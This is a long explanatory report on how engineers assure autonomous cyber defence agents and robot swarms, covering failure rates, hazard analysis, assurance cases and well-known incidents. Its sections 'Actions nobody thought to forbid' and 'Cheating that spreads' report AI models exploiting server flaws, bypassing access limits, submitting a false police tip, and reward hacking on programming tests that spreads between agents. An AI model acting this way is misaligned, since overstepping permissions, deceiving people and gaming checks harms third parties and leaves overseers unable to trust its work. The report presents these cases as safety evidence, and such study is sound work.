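# Safety and assurance of autonomous cyber agents and robot swarms

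## What does it mean to assure a cyber agent or a robot swarm?

Assurance is the engineering work of giving people good grounds to rely on a system before it can hurt anyone. Aircraft makers, railways and chemical plants have done it for decades. Its usual product is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use in a stated environment. The established methods are harder to apply to autonomous cyber agents, which defend computer networks by acting on them, and to robot swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. In both, behaviour arises from interaction, an adversary may interfere, and events move too fast for a person to approve each step.

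### A water utility and a hillside

A water utility uses office computers for billing and email, and a separate set of computers and networks, its operational technology (OT), to run the pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that detects attacks and acts against them without approval of each action. If an engineer's workstation with access to both systems started contacting machines it had never contacted before at three in the morning, the agent could cut it off within seconds. This would keep an intruder using the workstation away from the pumps, but if the traffic came from a routine software update, the night shift would needlessly be unable to monitor part of the plant.

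In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London adopted a broader definition that also includes hardening a network before an attack and restoring it afterwards. It covers only actions within the defended network, so it excludes striking back at an attacker's machines. These agents choose their actions in different ways. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes scripted agents, which run a fixed sequence of actions, from planning agents, which build a sequence from a model of the network's current state. Reinforcement-learning agents learn their policy by trial and reward, usually in a cyber gym (a simulated or emulated network where attacking and defending agents train). The newest kind uses a large language model to generate and explain its actions.

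A robot swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, with no central controller. For example, twenty small drones might search a hillside for a missing walker, all running the same short program. Each drone keeps clear of its neighbours, heads for ground that no drone has covered recently, and passes on what it has seen to any drone within radio range. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that swarms are attractive because they scale to different sizes and tolerate the failure of individual robots.

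The even coverage of the hillside is emergent behaviour because it arises from the drones' interactions and isn't written in any drone's program. Bad outcomes can emerge in the same way. If the rules happen to draw all twenty drones into one gully, a programmer could read the code many times without foreseeing it.

Engineers may write the controller for either system by hand or train it. The word "learning" covers two kinds of trained controller. A frozen controller learns from data during development and does not change after release. An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters or rules in response to data while in service, as when a drone retunes its flight control after chipping a propeller. Test results for a frozen controller at least describe the version in service, while those for an adaptive controller describe an earlier version.

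### Safety and security, verification and validation

IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical technology, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Safety engineers work from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as two drones on a collision course or a pump station without a working control screen. Security concerns people who want to cause trouble. Aviation keeps the two subjects apart and covers security in separate documents. In the United States, the main guidance on the safety of aircraft systems is the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*. It tells manufacturers to consider external events such as gusts, icing and bird strikes, but excludes sabotage from its definition of them. The European regulator EASA makes the same exclusion in *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024).

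That division of labour suits an airliner better than the water utility, where isolating a workstation for security can create a safety hazard by leaving an operator unable to see the plant. Doing nothing is not always safe either. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of about thirty specialists, uses the term "passive safety" for a system that remains safe if it performs no actions. A factory robot can often have that property, but a drone in the air does not, and neither does a cyber agent, because an attack continues while the agent sits idle.

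Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether it does what people need in its real environment. If the drones' specification requires five metres of separation and every test confirms it, the drones pass verification. But if gusts on the hillside regularly throw them six metres sideways, they fail validation, because the requirement itself was wrong. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product complies with the rules.

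### One failure in ten million hours

The worse a failure would be, the more evidence assurance requires. Industries express this through integrity levels, which are grades of required rigour or reliability. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, the strictest, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. It also sets targets for how often each class of failure may occur. The FAA's figures are average rates per flight hour, given as orders of magnitude rather than exact limits.

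| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 hours | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion hours | A |

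These targets are sensible conventions with a long record of service, but they began as rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited all systems together to one in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different figure, four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and reaches the same target by requiring an improvement on that rate. Swarms and cyber agents lack the decades of accident statistics needed to derive a comparable figure.

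A person who lives to a hundred lives for about 876,000 hours, as Vincent points out, so ten million hours is more than eleven such lives, or about 1,140 years. One drone flying day and night would have one such failure, on average, in that time. But the rate applies to each drone, and a thousand drones flying at once accumulate ten million flight hours in under fourteen months. The operator of a fleet that size should therefore expect such a failure roughly every year.

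Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate this low. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below one in ten million per hour, testers need about 3/λ, or thirty million, hours without a failure. A hundred drones flying continuously would take 34 years to log those hours, and a software update during that time would undermine the assumption of a constant rate.

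So regulators have never relied on counting failures alone. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states. It lets manufacturers use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous this work must be depends on the severity of the possible failure. EASA has said that an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example DAL A.

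Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 up to 4, under the standard IEC 61508. For a function that operates only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that runs constantly, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The software company itemis explains in its glossary that these numbers apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A software mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise, so a failure probability for it means little. The standard instead requires stricter development methods at each higher level. A SIL 3 rating for software therefore indicates how carefully it was developed, not a measured failure rate.

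Confidence in a development process depends on reviewers being able to trace each requirement through the design and into the code. This is especially difficult with trained controllers, because a neural network usually has no identifiable part that corresponds to a requirement such as "do not isolate the last working control station".

### Where the usual route breaks down

Conventional development follows the V model, in which engineers write requirements for the whole system, divide them among its parts, build the parts, and then test from the parts up to the whole. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) observes that existing standards and regulations for autonomous systems rest on this model, explicitly or implicitly, and argues that it is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour.

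Safety requirements for a swarm can be hard to divide among its robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. One requirement is that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any moment, since stationary robots can block people's way. This requirement can't be split into portions for individual robots, each of which can detect only the neighbours within range of its short-range radio. The programmer writes rules for one robot and then has to use simulation, experiment or mathematical modelling to find out what the whole swarm does. A robot can pass every test on its own and still be part of a swarm that blocks a doorway. The robot safety standards that Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed cover only individual robots.

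A swarm's spare members also offer less protection than they seem to. Under the FAA guidance, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. A manufacturer might be able to argue that the batteries in twenty drones fail independently, but it could not argue this about a program that all twenty run, because any mistake in the program is present in every drone and may affect them all at the same moment.

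Adversaries also make risk harder to calculate. An average frequency of icing is meaningful because icing occurs regardless of an aircraft's weaknesses, whereas an attacker studies the target first. Someone who works out which traffic pattern makes the utility's agent isolate a machine can produce that pattern on purpose and get the agent to disconnect the workstation the operators need. A rate per million hours measured in normal operation is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

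Assurance of a cyber agent should cover its effects on ordinary users as much as its response to attackers. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a defender trained without simulated legitimate users may learn policies that stop attacks but badly disrupt normal traffic. Such an agent could still meet every written requirement about attackers.

When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the modification affects the existing safety analysis. An adaptive controller modifies itself, possibly many times an hour, with no engineer available to make that assessment. Freezing the controller solves this problem, but as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes, the surroundings also change, and results obtained under the old assumptions may no longer hold. A company network, for example, acquires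 new machines and software all the time.

Finally, an aircraft safety analysis can assume that the pilots will deal with a failure if the warning is clear and the response needs no exceptional skill, after considering how long they need to react. An agent that isolates a workstation within seconds leaves people little time to react. The experts whom CSET and the Turing Institute interviewed wanted people to be able to redirect or terminate a cyber agent. That is a sound demand, but a stop button limits only the damage that occurs after somebody notices a problem.

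### What is in service and what is still experimental

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes robots in closed factories and warehouses as the clearest successes so far. Most other deployed autonomous systems also work within a narrowly defined operational design domain, the conditions under which their makers intend them to operate. The workshop participants considered this good engineering in many cases, but noted that these conditions are very different from those of an open street or a family home.

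Warehouse fleets are not swarms, however, because a central planner routes those hundreds of robots, as Zhou and Hunt (2026) point out in *Facultative Swarming*. The landmark true swarms they cite are demonstrations, such as a thousand small robots that assembled themselves into shapes and construction robots inspired by termites. They explain that true swarms have remained demonstrations partly because pure swarms give up the formal verifiability that industrial certification requires. They propose fleets that follow a central plan while communications work and swarm when communications fail. This design is appealing for drones that keep disappearing behind a hillside, but its assurance has to cover both modes and the switch between them. Swarms to date have also mostly had a single owner and a membership fixed in advance, and Zakir and colleagues describe security in the field as largely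 an afterthought.

Commercial security products have for years been able to quarantine a machine when a fixed rule fires. Cyber agents that work out their own course of action are much less mature. In 2023 CSET and the Turing Institute found none in operational use, and research in 2026 still treats deployment as a goal. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a project with British government funding, evaluates its agents in abstract simulations and presents better evaluation as a precondition for using them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) moves agents from a simulator to a range of virtual machines, but the researchers had built only one network to test them on.

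*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) is probably the most realistic of these experiments. It trains its defender on an emulated company network rather than in a simulator, using real software, published vulnerabilities and imitation users. The paper calls this an "operational network", but notes that the term does not mean a production network with real users and attackers.

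## How do these systems cause harm?

Few swarms or autonomous cyber agents are in service, so engineers have few accidents to learn from and must work out most of the possible ones in advance, a process called hazard analysis. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) concede in *Safety in Numbers* that no formal method exists for finding hazards and that engineers must find them by inspection, typically through "extreme brainstorming". Hunt and Hauert (2020) found in *A Checklist for Safe Robot Swarms* that researchers had still given limited consideration to assessing swarm safety systematically, and proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before deploying a swarm.

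The established methods at least give the brainstorming some order. The oldest of them starts from a list of the system's parts.

### Dead motors and a live radio

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace how each failure affects the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini applied it to a swarm they had designed, whose robots find and surround a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The robots have no information about their own positions, but each has a short-range radio and regularly broadcasts an "I am here" message that includes the identities of its neighbours. A single rule keeps the swarm together. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the missing one. If the count is at or below a threshold, typically two or three, the robot turns round,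 because it is probably leaving the swarm.

Winfield and Nembrini analysed six faults in a robot swarm: failure of the motors, the radio, the avoidance sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system, or everything at once. They worked out how each fault would affect five group behaviours (staying together, keeping the radio network connected, moving towards the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon) if it struck a small number of robots, which they put conservatively at under 5 per cent of the swarm. Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

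All six serious cases involve a robot that cannot travel but can still transmit. Its neighbours still count it as a member, so when they start to move away, the rule that holds the swarm together turns them back. The stuck robot holds the swarm back, and the swarm may never reach the beacon. Total power loss is the worst failure for the individual robot but the least harmful to the swarm, because the robot's radio also stops and the others steer round it as an obstacle.

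These gradings are qualitative. Three of the six serious cases rest on a cautious assumption that a control failure would leave the robot stationary, and in some simulations the swarm's pull towards the beacon overcame the anchor. Still, the result is evidence that a swarm cannot always tolerate a broken robot. Winfield and Nembrini suggest something like an immune response, in which robots identify partially failed neighbours and isolate them. That would give the swarm much the same power as the water utility's cyber agent, with the same risk of isolating the wrong target.

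### What spare robots can and cannot do

Suppose that ten robots each have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through a mission, and that the mission needs eight of them. If they fail independently, the chance of success is the chance that exactly eight, nine or ten survive:

45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 ≈ 0.93

If the mission has a hundred robots and needs eighty, the proportion of spares is the same, but the chance of success rises above 99.9 per cent. About ten robots will fail on average, with a standard deviation of three, so the twenty-one failures that would end the mission are very unlikely.

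If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a fault common to all the robots, such as a mistake in their shared program, both results must be multiplied by 0.98. They fall to about 91 per cent for the small swarm and 97.9 per cent for the large one, and adding robots cannot raise either above 98 per cent. In the large swarm, the shared fault is now about 25 times as likely to end the mission as separate breakdowns are, so halving the chance of that fault would help far more than adding another nine hundred robots.

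Winfield and Nembrini call swarms robust partly because they lack any common-mode failure point, which is fair only as a description of the hardware. Their swarm has no leader or central computer, but the robots share a program, and the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers only random faults, leaving design mistakes to other work.

The sum above also assumes that failed robots drop out harmlessly, which the anchoring result contradicts. Winfield and Nembrini try a formula that separates the two kinds of failure. If p₁ is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and p₆ the chance that it dies completely, the reliability of a swarm of N robots is

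R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, the best swarm size is only three or four. A swarm of a hundred would be about 90 per cent reliable, because each extra robot is another potential anchor. They rightly attach a "health warning" to this result, because the formula makes the overly simple assumptions that a single anchor is fatal and a single survivor is sufficient. They would like to study models that require a minimum number of working robots, like the eight in ten above, but say it is unclear how to determine that number for a real swarm.

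### One wrong setting, five hundred drones

On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell just after take-off in a 500-drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. The drones were technically a fleet rather than a robot swarm, because software assigned each one its path in advance, but the accident is a well-documented case of one error affecting many machines.

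According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept their launch data, and the crew did not have all 500 on the network until about five minutes before the show. The crew rebooted the fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. The file containing the final flight paths was never sent.

WDBO (2026), in *NTSB: Multiple errors led to Lake Eola drone show crash*, reported the investigators' later findings. The show's centre was about five metres out of position in the software, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees. A rotation of that size moves a point 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres, and the show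 ended up about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that the operator, Sky Elements, had no formal process for a second person to check such settings.

The pilot could have paused the show after the collisions. He judged that recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous than letting them finish, and the rest landed safely.

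Software can spread an error much further. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders, part of which runs in the core of Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. These were under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, explains that the new detection rules called for 21 input values, but the installed program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last position, so the program had never tried to read a value there. When the new rules required one, the program read past the end of its inputs and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing as they restarted, and technicians had to repair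 them by hand.

This failure involved no learning agent. A bug in an automated checker let the faulty rules through, and an automated system sent them out without first trying them on a small group of customers. A fleet of identical cyber agents could repeat a mistake just as quickly if they all received the same bad update or misread the same harmless traffic. The usual remedy is to release changes in stages, which CrowdStrike has since adopted for this type of update. With a defensive product, however, the machines updated last stay exposed in the meantime to whatever new attack the update was meant to stop.

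### When the defence does the damage

A cyber defence agent can do harm even without a faulty update. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for agents that would protect NATO's military systems, acknowledges that an agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or delete data. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, says that this risk must be balanced against the losses that could follow if the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (2021), by Ligo, Kott and Linkov, looks for ways to manage the risk through how engineers train and constrain an agent.

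Let p be the probability that an intruder controls a workstation, L the harm if the agent leaves that intruder connected, and C the harm from disconnecting the workstation. The agent should isolate the workstation when pL is greater than C. If L is a hundred times C, the agent should isolate whenever p is above 1 per cent, and close to that threshold about 99 in every 100 isolations will disconnect a machine that has no intruder. That may be acceptable for a laptop in the billing office. If the workstation is the operators' only view of the chlorine dosing, C might be half of L, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. But C depends on what the plant is doing at that moment, which an agent that monitors only network traffic can't observe.

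The lower the agent's threshold for disconnecting a machine, the easier it is for an attacker to trick it into disconnecting the operators' workstation. Account lockouts have the same weakness. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of this agent would examine how each of its parts could fail. The feed of network logs might stop, leaving the agent without data. Its server might crash, or a network switch might fail to carry out the agent's command and leave the intruder connected. These are real hazards, but they don't include the agent disconnecting the wrong machine while all its parts are working.

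System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses on a system's commands instead of its parts. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, with commands running one way and feedback the other, and look for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for "isolate the workstation".

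| How the command becomes unsafe | At the water utility |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | An intruder moves from the workstation to the pumps |
| The agent gives it in the wrong circumstances | Operators lose their only working control screen |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | The agent cuts off the main screen before the spare one has started |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The workstation reconnects while the intruder's software is still on it |

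Analysts turn each row into a design constraint, then look for ways the system could break it. For the second row, the constraint might be that the agent must never isolate the last working control station. The agent could break this constraint if its inventory still listed a spare station that technicians had taken away for repair. It could then isolate the main station and leave the operators unable to see what is happening, even though every component worked as designed.

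An FMEA could catch this too, but only if somebody thought to list "inventory out of date" as a failure. STPA is more likely to catch it because the diagram includes the information the agent acts on. The Orlando accident fits the method well because "launch" is an unsafe command when the assigned paths don't match the drones' positions on the ground.

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't supply figures for a reliability calculation. It also relies on a diagram of control relationships, which is awkward to draw for a swarm in which every robot influences its neighbours and there is no central controller. Winfield and Nembrini found the anchoring failure by working through a list of parts instead. It seems hard to justify using only STPA or only a part-by-part analysis for a swarm or a cyber agent in a serious role.

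### Actions nobody thought to forbid

STPA needs a list of commands. For agents built on large language models, that list is very long because, for example, an agent with a web browser can do most of what a person can do with one.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 October 2026, describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.

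On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was about the murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, which says the model's instructions barred it from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting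 it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these actions minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action when the model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier would probably have missed the false tip, since visiting webpages was the task.

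A list of prohibitions protects only against what its writers foresaw. If a water utility forbids its agent from isolating pump controllers, the agent might still revoke the password of the operator on duty.

### Cheating that spreads

Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is counted once for each round in which it submitted work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special code to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

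When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record, which showed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid found that most of this increase came from one line telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

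This undermines the independence that redundancy relies on. If a job needs eight honest agents out of ten, and each cheats independently 7 per cent of the time, the team succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. If the cheating rate is 94 per cent, the team practically never succeeds. Testing the agents one at a time would show only the 7 per cent rate, even though the agents and their instructions are the same in both cases.

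Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest teammates in the team chat worked much better, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted.

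Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. No submission was labelled "accepted". Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Warnings held it to 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

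The results also depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. It is reasonable to worry that a team of cyber defence agents would copy a teammate who closes alerts without investigating them, but these experiments don't show that.

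The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The foundation says it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged behaviour they had begun on their own.

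## How is an assurance case built?

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of ways their system could hurt someone. Before they can use the system, they have to explain why the list is good enough and why each hazard on it is under control. An assurance case sets out that explanation so somebody else can check it.

Engineers begin with a top claim about the system and state the context in which it applies. They choose a strategy for breaking the claim into sub-claims, and keep going until a test report, a calculation or a proof can support each sub-claim directly. They record their assumptions as they go. Much of the difficulty is in justifying the steps between claims, because even excellent test results don't support a claim until someone explains why they are relevant to the hazard.

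Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes GSN's six main elements: goals, strategies, solutions (the GSN term for pieces of evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications.

### A drone in a mine

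One project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* concerned drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and a drone may lose its radio link. The project team concentrated on getting the drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The hazards included hitting the mine's equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. A small invented case for such a drone could use the six elements like this:

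| Element | Purpose | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The drone is acceptably safe to inspect the east tunnel |
| Context | How to read the claim | The tunnel is empty of people, and the mine has agreed a definition of "acceptably safe" |
| Strategy | How to break the claim down | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Assumption | Something taken as true | The hazard analysis found every serious hazard |
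| Justification | Why a choice is reasonable | Each hazard has its own controls, so the team can argue about each separately |
| Solution | Evidence for a claim | A report of battery tests |

One of the hazards is that the drone runs out of power on its way back, falls and starts a fire. The matching sub-claim is that it always has enough charge to return and land. Suppose that the battery lasts 20 minutes, that the return takes up to 1.2 times as long as the outward flight because of the mine's ventilation, and that the team wants two minutes in reserve. If the drone flies outward for t minutes, then

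t + 1.2t + 2 ≤ 20

which gives a limit of about 8.2 minutes. The team programs the drone to turn back after eight.

Three smaller claims now need evidence. Discharge tests can show that the battery lasts 20 minutes, and flights with the ventilation fans at full power can show how long the return takes. The team could use tests or a mathematical proof to support the claim that the software always turns the drone back in time. The formula connects these three claims to the one about getting home.

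But the team tested new batteries. If a year of use cuts the battery's life to 17 minutes, the drone still needs 8 + 9.6 = 17.6 minutes to get out and back, so it runs out of power about 36 seconds before it gets home. The test results were correct, but the team had wrongly assumed, without writing it down, that batteries in service perform like the ones in the laboratory.

### Guidance for autonomous systems

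Teams can usually base a case on an existing structure. Researchers at the University of York have published argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for a particular system's details, along with instructions for producing the evidence.

The main guidance for components that engineers train on data, such as the drone's obstacle detector, is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021). AMLAS has six stages, in which the team defines the component's role in the system, writes its safety requirements, assembles the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. At the end of each stage, the team fills in part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process yields.

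Translating a system's safety requirements into requirements for its components is awkward. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The car's detector only draws boxes on camera images, so the detector's requirement is that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. Someone then has to argue that 10 per cent is tight enough for the car to behave safely.

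Verification results must also be connected to the conditions the system will meet in use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes testing a road-sign detector in increasing amounts of simulated fog. In this illustration, the detector fails its requirement above a fog level of 0.5, so the test result supports the assurance case only if the team can also show that fog on the car's routes stays below that level.

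AMLAS covers only the component, so even a flawless AMLAS case for the drone's obstacle detector would provide no assurance about the battery. It takes the system's safety requirements as an input and records the assumption that they are correct. It focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that finishes before release, which suits frozen controllers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to controllers trained by trial and reward, and Abeywickrama and colleagues have adapted it to swarms.

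In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out eight stages for assuring a whole autonomous system, from defining its operating conditions to verifying the finished system. They want the conditions defined in some detail. For an office robot, listing "walls" isn't enough, because some sensors can't detect glass walls.

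The top claim in SACE has two branches, one for operation within the defined conditions and one for operation outside them. So if the mine drone's defined conditions exclude thick dust, its team still has to show that the drone recognises when the dust is too thick and that whatever it does next is safe.

SACE assumes that the team already has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", which is arguably the hardest part. Its activities end when the system enters service, and it covers one system at a time, so it leaves out the added risks of several systems working together.

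UL 4600 is a standard from the American safety organisation UL for products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added driverless lorries. The standard also covers mining machines and small drones. It lists topics that every safety case must address and provides long sets of prompts to help teams avoid overlooking something. According to UL, it does not set pass/fail criteria for safety or an acceptable level of risk.

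The people who write the case therefore also define "safe" in it, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. That flexibility is useful for unfamiliar machines, but it means a great deal depends on the assessor's judgement. The standard requires an independent assessor, who need not come from outside the company, according to a principal contributor's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". It also excludes most details of information security, which would be central to a case for a cyber defence agent.

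### Reasons a claim might be false

Engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, all of which the drone's battery argument could face:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the drone ran out of power last Tuesday.
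- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the fact that the team tested only new batteries.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The formula allows for flying out and back, but not for hovering while a truck moves out of the way. The drone could run out of power even if every figure in the formula were right.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a systematic search for defeaters part of writing the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that teams record their reasons, especially when they dismiss a defeater, so that a reviewer can check them.

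*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views of what refuting a defeater, or doubt about the argument, is worth. One is that the refutation only restores the argument to where it was before the doubt was raised. The other is that the team deserves some extra confidence for having looked for problems and dealt with them. The second view seems right if the search was serious, but a team could also earn credit by inventing weak objections and refuting them.

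### Putting a number on confidence

Many researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim, usually by giving each piece of evidence a number and combining the numbers up through the argument. Suppose that a top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and that the team is 95 per cent confident in each. If the ten are independent, the confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50 per cent. The confidence in the top claim can therefore be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on how the doubts are related, which is usually what the team knows least about.

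Some methods avoid reducing everything to a single probability. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r successful tests and s failures, a standard version of it gives

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

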